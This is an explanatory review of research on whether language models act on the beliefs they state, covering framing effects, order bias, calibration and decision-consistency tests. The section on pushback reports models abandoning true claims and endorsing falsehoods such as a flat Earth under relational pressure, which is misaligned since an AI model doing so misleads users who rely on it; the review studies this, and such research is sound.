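# Do Language Models Act on What They Say They Believe? Consistency Across Prompts and the Idea of Fragmented Belief

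## What does it mean for a model's words and actions to agree?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them for opinions, probabilities and descriptions of themselves, and also give them tasks such as writing and running code, searching the web, and advising on whether a patient needs a test. A model's words and actions do not always match. It may call an event likely and then decline to act on that judgment, or describe itself as cautious and then choose a risky bet. Sometimes a small change in the wording of the request is enough to cause the mismatch.

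The question matters in practice because many worries about AI systems assume that these systems have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that deceiving someone means misleading them knowingly. Calling a model deceptive is therefore useful only if the beliefs we can prompt it to state help predict its behaviour. The question also interests philosophers, who disagree about whether these systems have beliefs at all.

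### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose results depend on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards every conversation with the model uses the same ones. The network takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Given "The cat sat on the", for example, it assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark" (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*).

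Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, separates the network, a bare function that never utters anything by itself, from the conversational agent that engineers build around it. An inner loop picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. An outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of the bare function, which is entirely passive, and advises caution even when attributing beliefs to the agent. When people report what "the model" said or did, they nearly always mean the agent.

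The prompt is the text given to the model. It often includes more than the user's question, because a developer can put instructions before the question. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. Only what is in the weights or the context window can affect the reply, so nothing carries over from an old conversation to a new one unless someone adds the old material to the prompt.

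An instance is the model together with the text currently in its context window. Two people talking to the same model at the same time are talking to two instances, which have the same weights but different information. It is not obvious whether a belief would belong to the model or to an instance. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each session produces a separate agent, so that one playing chess would want to win and would not care about the poem another is writing. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers likewise says that the thing we talk to belongs to a single conversation, and he speaks of its "quasi-beliefs".

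Whether a model's words and actions agree also depends on which character is speaking. A model first learns to continue an enormous range of human writing, including the speech of many sorts of people, and is then trained to be useful in conversation. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the first stage teaches the model to simulate many characters and the second refines one of them, the Assistant. A persona is any character the model speaks as, whether the default Assistant or one that a user assigns. If a user asks for a medieval astronomer and the astronomer puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, this should not count as an inconsistency in the Assistant. Other cases are less clear. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) notes that a hostile prompt can make one instance behave, partway through a conversation, as though it had acquired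 a new character.

Finally, the same prompt can yield different answers by chance. The program usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities or an adjusted version of them, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. If a model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time, two fresh attempts will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), with no change in the model or the question. Models that reason in writing before they answer add a second source of chance, since an early step in the reasoning shapes what follows. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written.

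A single pair of conflicting answers is weak evidence. Repeating the questions helps, but how often a model gives an answer still doesn't measure how confident it is in that answer. Keeling and Street, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, object that the user's choice of sampling temperature changes how consistent the answers look.

### Three comparisons

The simplest check compares a model's statements with each other. For example, we can ask for the chance of rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, for the chance that it stays dry. If the answers are 70% and 50%, they can't both be right, because they should add up to 100%. This check assumes only that the two questions concern the same thing. It requires no assumptions about the model's goals because it doesn't look at the model's actions, so a model could pass it and still ignore its own forecasts when it acts.

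Comparing a model's statements with its actions is harder, because a belief alone does not lead to an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard example of someone who expects rain, who will take an umbrella only if they also believe it will keep them dry and do not want to get wet. Anyone who calls a model inconsistent for predicting rain but not taking an umbrella is assuming that the model has both that further belief and that desire.

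The remaining option is to compare the model's actions with each other and ignore what it says it believes. For example, Smolin and Wilder use the decision whether to test a patient for kidney disease. A researcher can instruct the model to test whenever the chance of disease exceeds one third, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or present the decision as a bet that wins two points or loses one. For someone who cares only about the best average result, these are three framings of the same problem, meaning that they present it differently without changing its substance. A model that orders the test under one framing but not another has acted inconsistently, whatever probability it would have stated.

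Smolin and Wilder list published complaints of each sort: probabilities that violate the rules of probability, stated beliefs that do not fit actions, and decisions that change with the framing. They add that people do all of this too. The complaints are distinct because a model can be fully consistent in two of these respects and fail in the third. For example, a model might always say 60% and always turn down the corresponding bet, however the question and the offer are worded.

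Because a language model mostly produces text, whether its output is a statement or an action can depend on what happens as a result. "I vote to eliminate Player 3" is a move if a game then removes Player 3, but only an answer if it appears in a questionnaire. Goldstein and Levinstein think a system that produces text can still really act. They argue that a person who spent their whole life typing could still have beliefs and desires, and that models with access to code editors and web browsers already carry out long tasks. Many experiments, however, use choices whose consequences exist only in the prompt, and a model may choose differently when the consequences are real, such as the deletion of a file.

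It also matters whether the statement and the action being compared come from the same conversation. If the model has just written "60%", that figure is in its context window when it is offered the bet, and the two may agree only because the model is staying consistent with its earlier text. Using separate conversations avoids this problem, but it means comparing two instances of the model.

### What the words are about

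A model's statements also differ in subject. Some are about the world, such as a statement that a patient probably has kidney disease. Some express preferences or values, such as a liking for creative writing or a commitment to honesty. Others describe the model itself. The model's behaviour can match one kind of statement without matching the others.

Beliefs and preferences are difficult to test separately. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. If she had stayed on the sofa, an observer could not have told whether she didn't want a beer or didn't think there was one in the fridge. Researchers face the same problem when they study a model's preferences. A model's stated preference is what it says it prefers, and its revealed preference is what its choices in concrete tasks imply. But researchers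 can infer a preference from a choice only if they assume something about what the model thinks each option involves. A forced-choice question, which allows two answers and no "it depends", will produce an apparent preference even if the model has none.

A model can be wrong about itself without being wrong about the subject it is working on. Marks and colleagues recount how a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported running code on its own MacBook Pro. A self-description can also match behaviour because the model learned the description first and then acted on it, without having observed anything about itself. In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin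 responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

### A 60% chance and a refused bet

Suppose, as in Smolin and Wilder's example, that a model gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not, so to someone who believes the 60% it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. More generally, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one breaks even at a probability of 1/(*r* + 1), which is one third when *r* = 2. Refusing makes sense only below that probability, so the refusal is inconsistent with the model's stated 60%.

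Sampling noise is the first explanation to rule out. If the model would accept this bet nine times in ten, one refusal means very little, so researchers need to ask both questions many times.

Or the model may have interpreted "2:1" the other way round, as staking two points to win one. That bet breaks even at a probability of two thirds, so a model that puts the probability at 60% should refuse it. Spelling out the payoffs removes that ambiguity. The forecast can also misrepresent the model's own belief if the model interpreted the request as a question about what most forecasters would say.

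A third possibility is risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder mention in a footnote that it could make it rational to behave differently in betting contexts, but they take no position on whether it does. The aversion would have to be strong, because with these numbers refusing is the better choice only if losing a point matters more than three times as much as winning one. One can test this explanation by dropping the bet and instructing the model to act whenever the probability exceeds one third, which makes attitudes to risk irrelevant.

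But the model may just be obeying instructions or following its training. The developer's part of the prompt may forbid gambling, or training may have taught the Assistant to avoid it. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the goals of current agents come from the user's prompt, so any desires we read into their actions depend on instructions. Such a refusal doesn't indicate how likely the model thinks the event is.

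The last explanation is that no belief lies behind either output. "60%" is a plausible reply to a request for a forecast, a polite refusal is a plausible reply to an offer to gamble, and nothing connects the two. Changing the evidence can test this. If stronger evidence raises the stated number and also makes the model more likely to bet, then both outputs depend on something they share, even if the model's cut-off for betting is in the wrong place. A model that refuses at 60% and reliably accepts at 80% is miscalibrated in its decisions, but they still vary with how likely the event is.

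Smolin and Wilder apply this reasoning by inferring a latent belief, a single hidden quantity, from some of a model's answers about a case and testing how well it predicts the others. Mismatches between equivalent framings are pronounced in weaker models and largely absent in the strongest. These explanations are compatible, and philosophers would add another, called fragmentation, in which the model may hold information that guides its forecasts but not its bets.

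### Three ideas of what a belief is

Whether the refused bet counts against the model's having a belief depends on what a belief is. One answer is interpretationism. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, say that a system has a certain set of beliefs and desires exactly when its behaviour is "predicted sufficiently well" by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. According to an earlier statement of the view, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), the hypothesis must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and must predict accurately across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. For example, we say a neighbour believes a hurricane may be coming because that one belief makes sense of the boarded windows, the phone calls and the stock of provisions. Beliefs and desires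 must be attributed together, since neither predicts anything without the other. Some interpretationists accept that when two incompatible sets of beliefs fit the behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which set the system has.

On the second idea, representationalism, a belief is a representation of how things are that is stored inside the believer and plays the right part in thought and action. Someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and recalls it when a snail appears on a screen. The belief is the representation that was stored in the meantime. Good predictions are then evidence of a belief, but the belief doesn't consist in them. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate the difference with a model that brings up a personal detail the user mentioned earlier. An interpretationist can already say that something in the system formed a belief and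 used it, whereas a representationalist will also look for an internal state that carries the detail and helps produce the reply. One tool for this is a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

The third idea, dispositionalism, treats a belief as a bundle of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a thing can have one without showing it, just as salt is soluble even while it is dry. Someone who believes it will rain tends to say so when asked, rely on it when making plans, draw conclusions from it and show surprise at a clear sky. More liberal versions also include private responses, such as feeling surprised, so a person in Moscow in 1937 who silently opposed Stalin's purges can count as believing they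 were wrong. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare beliefs, on this view, to personality traits such as extraversion, since neither need depend on a single inner state. A model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses the bet has one of the tendencies that go with thinking the event likely, and seems to lack another.

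## How much do a model's answers change when only the wording changes?

If believing something means having many tendencies that go together, a belief should show up however the question is worded. When describing the same thing differently changes the answer, psychologists call it a framing effect. In the classic test, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the sure option. When that option is described as 400 people dying for certain, they tend to gamble.

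Binz and Schulz found the effect in GPT-3 in 2023, and Echterhoff and colleagues found it among several other biases in 2024, as Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) recount in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Flusberg and Holmes (2024), in *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, tried a wider range of wordings and reproduced some human framing effects but not others. Also in 2024, Moore and colleagues reworded, translated and reformatted questions. They found models fairly consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones, according to Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*. Since then, models trained to reason before answering have become much steadier on gambles with stated odds, and recent models keep their answers longer when a user argues with them, but other kinds of rewording still change models'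 answers a good deal.

### Separating wording from chance

Researchers distinguish a framing effect from sampling noise by giving the model each wording many times, in fresh conversations, and comparing how much its answers vary within a wording with how much they vary between wordings.

In an invented example, a model recommends an operation 90% of the time when the prompt gives the success rate and 60% of the time when it gives the failure rate. Two answers to the first wording disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and two answers to the second disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), an average of 33%. An answer to the first and an answer to the second disagree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Most of that 42% is random variation between answers to the same wording, and framing adds only 9 points. For any yes-or-no question, this increase equals the square of the gap between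 the two rates, here 0.3² = 0.09. Disagreement rates therefore make a moderate framing effect look small, and the 30-point gap is easier to interpret.

The number of repeats also matters. If a model makes a recommendation in nine of ten answers under one wording and six of ten under another, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 30-point gap runs from −6 to +66 points, so the wording may have no effect. With a hundred answers per wording and the same rates, the interval runs from about 19 to 41 points.

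*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for high-stakes advice about health, money, careers and legal claims. The prompts gave either the chance of a good outcome ("60% chance of success") or the chance of missing it ("40% chance of not succeeding"), and the model answered yes, no or uncertain. In a check on three models, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.12% of the time, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34.32% of the time, far more than random variation would produce.

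In the main run, which covered 240 scenarios and seven models, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. But only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", which a forced choice between yes and no would have hidden. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording.

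A model's answers can also depend on the particular sentence the researcher happened to write, and repeating the prompt doesn't remove that effect. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of their scenarios, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording fixed. The size of the framing effect still varied between versions, by 7 points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least consistent. With only one sentence per framing, researchers can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the rest of the wording.

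### Order and labels

Swapping the order of two options should give a model no information about them, so it is the cleanest rewording to study. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios and required them to answer with only A or B. Each portfolio listed its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return may vary. None of the models wrote out any reasoning before answering.

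The models responded consistently to the portfolios' risks and returns. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. When a model preferred a first portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the choices, value = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* the standard deviation and *β* the strength of the aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse by this measure, though *β* varied almost fourfold between them.

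Buchanan and Foster then offered models the same portfolio as both option A and option B. An indifferent chooser should pick each letter half the time. They scored this as 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), which gives 1 for an even split and 0 when the model always picks the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. They also tested adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two. This should not have changed the odds between the original two, but for some models it changed them a lot. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds shifting by a factor of about 15.

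| Model | Prefers the better portfolio | Ranks consistently | Treats identical options alike | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

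The high scores in the first two columns don't reflect how much order affects the model's choices, because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and subtracted the effect of position before scoring. Suppose that a portfolio's merits add 1 to the log-odds of choosing it (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities), and that coming first adds 2 while coming second subtracts 2. The model will then pick the better portfolio 95% of the time when it comes first and only 27% of the time when it comes second. After the correction, this model still counts as preferring the better portfolio, but a user who asks once will mostly see the effect of the order.

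Buchanan and Foster reply that position decides the outcome only when the options are close, and that choosing either of two identical portfolios does no harm. That is a fair point about portfolios, but it is less reassuring when the choice is between, say, two treatments with similar overall merit and very different side effects.

### Gains and losses

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the disease problem and three similar problems, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, to six models that answered without reasoning first. They wrote each problem in both gain and loss wording, so the topic could not explain any difference in the answers. Across 11,519 choices, all six models showed the usual human pattern. When the prompt contained only the problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the safe option 27 percentage points less often under loss wording, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it 79 points less often,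 falling from 84% to 5%.

In other runs, all six models could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points when it could open up to four, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the added detail counted against the gamble, so the cards may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

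Reasoning models seem less sensitive to how a choice is presented. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave twenty models and 360 people choices between gambles. The order of the options and the use of gain or loss wording had little effect on the reasoning models but a strong effect on the conversational models. They also compared open models from the same families and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning made the difference. This makes sense, because a model that works out the average payoff will get the same result with either wording.

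Reasoning doesn't seem to protect advice from changes in wording in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the steady reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, yet its recommendation changed in 33% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' main run, and GPT-5's changed about as often. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios give a probability without saying how much each outcome is worth, so the model can't calculate an average payoff, which is probably why reasoning helped less.

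### Cues in the surrounding text

A prompt can change the setting while keeping the options the same. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), twelve models chose between standard and premium versions of everyday products in 140,000 trials. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure (a hedonic cue), and others presented it as a chore (a functional cue). For example, the user had either just earned a small reward and wanted a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase for no special reason.

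On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product under a hedonic cue. The treat cue raised premium choices by 248% compared with its functional counterpart. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised them by 36%, even though the user kept any unspent balance either way. Price and quality still affected the models' choices. Doubling the premium option's relative price cut premium choices by 15 points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44 points.

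Sun and colleagues ran four Qwen 3 models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues on any of them, and it significantly increased the effect on two. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive either, as the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. So reasoning models are steady on gambles, but they do not resist context in general.

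*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve, used games based on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the result. Most models favoured an equal split, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people. When the researchers masked the social context in the prompt, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves. Assigning the model a persona had a more limited effect.

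Reading about other people's choices can also change a model's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B coin-toss bets and estimated how heavily each weighed losses relative to equal gains. With nothing to read beforehand, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. The ratio was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in humans, even though that paper described loss aversion as a bias. After an abstract that reported hardly any loss aversion, the ratio was 1.04.

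GPT-4o's prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, so it may only have been following instructions. A separate experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih, which left out that instruction, partly addresses this concern. They described invented results from human bettors and then asked the models to make their own choices. Qwen weighed losses at 1.74 times gains when the people in the story were loss averse, and at about 0.93 times when they were gain seeking. Changing the number of people in the story from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference. A reader who treated the results as evidence about sensible betting should have given the larger sample more weight.

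### Longer answers

Most tests of a model's values ask for a short reply, but people often want several paragraphs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) tested whether a model favours the same values in short and long replies. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should tell others about her health, which sets honesty and courage against privacy. For the short replies, the model picked an action, and an algorithm designed to rank players in team games inferred which of 301 values its choices favoured. For the long replies, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on its preferred values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier counted as preferred.

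The two rankings correlated only weakly in the models tested, which came from five families and all had fewer than ten billion weights. Length also mattered among the long answers, since rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings from 5. Later training to make the models helpful modestly improved consistency.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement. Choosing to disclose is a different task from putting honesty first in a list of arguments, and each ranking has its own error, so the two can correlate weakly even if the same values lie behind both. Nair and Wang also sampled the long answers ten times each and compared the rankings. One family, OLMo, ranked values inconsistently even across these samples, which may explain why its long answers agreed so poorly with its short ones. Still, a developer who learns a small model's values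 from multiple-choice questions has little reason to expect the same priorities in its essays.

### Pushback in conversation

In an argument, the question stays the same while the conversation around it grows. Sokol and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would keep any of its commitments through an argument. They call a belief "core" if many others depend on it, so that giving it up would force revisions elsewhere. We would expect someone who holds such a belief to keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. For example, most people who lose a debate with a clever sceptic still think that the Earth is round.

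The researchers chose five false claims: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. Each model began by rejecting the claim. The user then tried up to twenty moves to change its answer, without ever offering evidence about the claim. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text has no real knowledge, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgment about whether it was true.

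Appeals to the relationship were enough to make all eight models available in October 2025 give in, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals outright. They gave in later, usually after conceding that they could not independently verify their own training and then accepting that this cast doubt on the particular fact.

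The experiment shows that every model could be led to surrender, but not how often this would happen. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a surrender in any run as a failure. With twenty turns per run, a model had 100 chances to surrender. If it had an independent 2% chance of surrendering on each turn, it would still fail 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Successive turns in a conversation are not independent, so this is only an illustration of how demanding the criterion is.

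It is also unclear what some models meant when they gave up a claim. When asked to rely on the user's judgment, GPT-4o replied "let us walk together on this shared ground" and then described a flat world with lantern-like stars. The researchers excluded replies that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model might play along without saying so. They also didn't test people with the same script. The results are good evidence that these models don't always defend such claims, but weaker evidence that they have no core beliefs.

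### When is a change of answer a fault?

Changing the wording sometimes changes the information. If a friend says that an operation "has a 20% chance of failing" instead of saying that it usually works, a listener may reasonably infer that the friend is worried. The disease problem may have a similar flaw. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, cites work by David Mandel in which the effect in humans largely disappeared after accounting for how people interpret the numbers. For example, someone may take "200 people are saved" to mean at least 200, which leaves room for more survivors than "400 people will die". Chandramouli and Gernand note that their own two versions of the outbreak may not be exact complements. That scenario produced almost all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after the models had read some cards.

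The shopping cues clearly carry information, because a user who mentions wanting a treat has indicated what they care about. A good shop assistant would respond to that too, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer the user's preferences from context. Responding to the gift card is harder to justify, since the card changes neither the product nor what the user can do with the money left over. In the dictator game, a reason to share depends on having someone to share with, so masking the social context may remove a relevant fact. Changes in order or labels give a model no such reason to change its answer.

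One way to check is to supply any information the wording might have left out. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their prompts to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a prompt is repeated unchanged. Part of this drop is expected, because the rewriting makes the two prompts nearly alike. However, instructing the models to work out the missing probability and rely on the numbers reduced the share only to 22.8%. The models can certainly subtract 40 from 100, but they did not always use the result in their advice.

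People are inconsistent in these ways too, so a framing effect alone can't show that a model has no beliefs. How the size of the effect compares between people and models is less certain. Chandramouli and Gernand gave their scenarios to 198 students. In decisions made after reading at most one card, students chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. That 19-point gap (calculated before rounding) is smaller than any of the six models' gaps without cards. But the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and those scenarios covered different topics from the loss scenarios, so the researchers decline to compare the sizes.

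Ge and colleagues do compare people with conversational models, and report that gain or loss wording affected people considerably less. Their measure casts some doubt on this result, because it treats a chooser as consistent when they pick an option as often with gains as they reject it with losses. Someone who always takes the sure thing with gains and always gambles with losses would get a perfect score, even though that is the pattern that made the disease problem famous.

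The disease problem is also limited in what it can show about anyone's preferences, because its two options save the same number of people on average. A chooser who cares only about that average has no reason to favour either, so a slight change in wording can decide the choice. Sun and colleagues found something similar in shopping, where cues had the most effect on choices that the model had been least sure about under neutral wording. A model can therefore swing widely between evenly matched options and still have firm preferences elsewhere. It is harder to explain in this way why models abandon 2 + 2 = 4 under pressure, because they began by rejecting the alternative outright.

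## Do the probabilities a model states predict its decisions?

Even when a model's advice shifts with the wording of a question, it can still depend on how likely the model considers an outcome. To test this, researchers ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, then compare the answers across many cases. In the two most systematic studies, both from 2026, stated probabilities predicted the strongest models' decisions well and weaker models' decisions less well. Other researchers have found models betting against their own forecasts, or risking heavy penalties on answers they rated as doubtful. The design of the experiments explains some but not all of that conflict.

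### Being right is a separate question

Most research on stated probabilities checks whether they are accurate. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models, like people, are overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and were underconfident on easy ones. But a miscalibrated probability can still guide decisions. A doctor who says 90% when the right figure is 70% is overconfident, but her decisions are consistent with her stated probability if she treats all such patients as near-certain cases.

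A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other, like the earlier forecasts of 70% for rain and 50% for a dry day. Someone who paid 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it stays dry, would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by asking it for 14 forecasts on each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The inconsistencies were mostly small. They would have let a bettor lock in an average profit of about 0.2% of the money staked, and at least 1% in six of the 100 cases.

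Models with this kind of coherence don't seem more likely to act on their forecasts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient is ill, both with and without one further fact about the patient. They checked whether the probability without the fact equals the average of the probabilities given each possible value of the fact, weighted by how likely the model thinks each value is. The gap was usually larger for the models than for a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. It was not necessarily smaller for the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities.

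### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Yamin and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its decisions. For each patient, whose diagnosis they already knew, they recorded the stated probability *p*, the action *a* that the model chose in a separate conversation, and the truth *θ*, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not.

They required two things of the stated probability. One is sufficiency: *p* should contain everything about the outcome that the action shows. In symbols,

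*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*, which means Pr(*a* | *p*, *θ*) = Pr(*a* | *p*).

Once we know the stated probability, knowing the model's decision shouldn't help us predict any better whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, then diagnoses half of them as ill. If 45% of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill but only 15% of the others, the model was distinguishing between patients in a way that its stated probability didn't reflect. Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say".

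Sufficiency is not enough by itself. A model that reported random probabilities and took random actions would satisfy it, because its actions would reveal nothing about anyone. So Yamin and colleagues also required monotonicity, meaning that choices move in step with the stated probability. With two actions, this says that a model should become more likely to diagnose the condition as *p* rises. Their models could also defer, so they needed a version for three actions:

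Σ *q*ₐ(*p*)·*d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′)·*d*ₐ whenever *p* < *p*′.

Here *q*ₐ(*p*) is the chance of choosing action *a* when the stated probability is *p*, and *d*ₐ is how much better that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. For illustration, the weights could be 0 for "not ill", 0.5 for "defer" and 1 for "ill". If a model chooses "not ill" 80% of the time and "defer" 20% of the time when its stated probability is low, it scores 0.1. If it chooses "ill" 60% of the time, "defer" 30% and "not ill" 10% when its stated probability is high, it scores 0.75, so its choices have moved in the right direction.

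The researchers counted a violation only if no set of weights would make the score rise. They therefore did not have to assume particular weights, which matters because nobody knows how much weight a given model gives a missed diagnosis. Many explanations of a mismatch, including the risk aversion that might account for a refused bet, attribute unusual preferences to the model.

The conditions also apply to models that choose imperfectly. Yamin and colleagues allowed for any agent whose choice probabilities maximise Σ *q*ₐ*U*ₐ − *C*(*q*), where *U*ₐ is the expected value of an action given the agent's belief, and *C* is a cost that can make it spread its choices or stay close to a default. They proved that any such agent meets both conditions with respect to its real belief. Conversely, if a model's answers meet both, then some agent of this general kind (with a slightly weaker requirement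 on *C*) could have held the stated probabilities as its beliefs and behaved identically. Sufficiency also holds under common forms of loss aversion, so these can't explain a model's failure to meet it.

### Four medical tasks

The experiments covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The cases for the first two came from hospital records and a large US health survey, and a pediatrician built probability models for the other two. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

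All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the strict test of sufficiency. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. To see how much the failures mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability, with and without the model's decision. Adding the decision cut the prediction error by 16% on average for heart disease but only 2% for fever. For diabetes, it cut the error by about 30% with Llama and hardly at all with the other models.

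| Model | Error removed by adding the decision | Spread of repeated probabilities | Shift after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 8.9 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |

These are averages over four tasks. The intervals for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1 include zero, so their apparent gains from adding the decision may be due to chance.

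Monotonicity held up better. In nine of the sixteen combinations, the models' choices clearly moved in step with their stated probabilities. In six more, including all four on diabetes, the data were consistent with a range where the choices stayed flat as the probabilities changed. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

The third column of the table shows how much stated probabilities varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The last column shows how far they moved when the researchers added a sentence telling the model it would be scored by squared error. That scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, so it gives a model no reason to change its answer. If answers to the same prompt have a spread of 10 points, two independent answers typically differ by about 14 (10 × √2). By that standard, only Llama's average shift was larger than chance would produce.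 On diabetes, its answers to the same prompt varied by only 4 points, but the added sentence moved them by 25.

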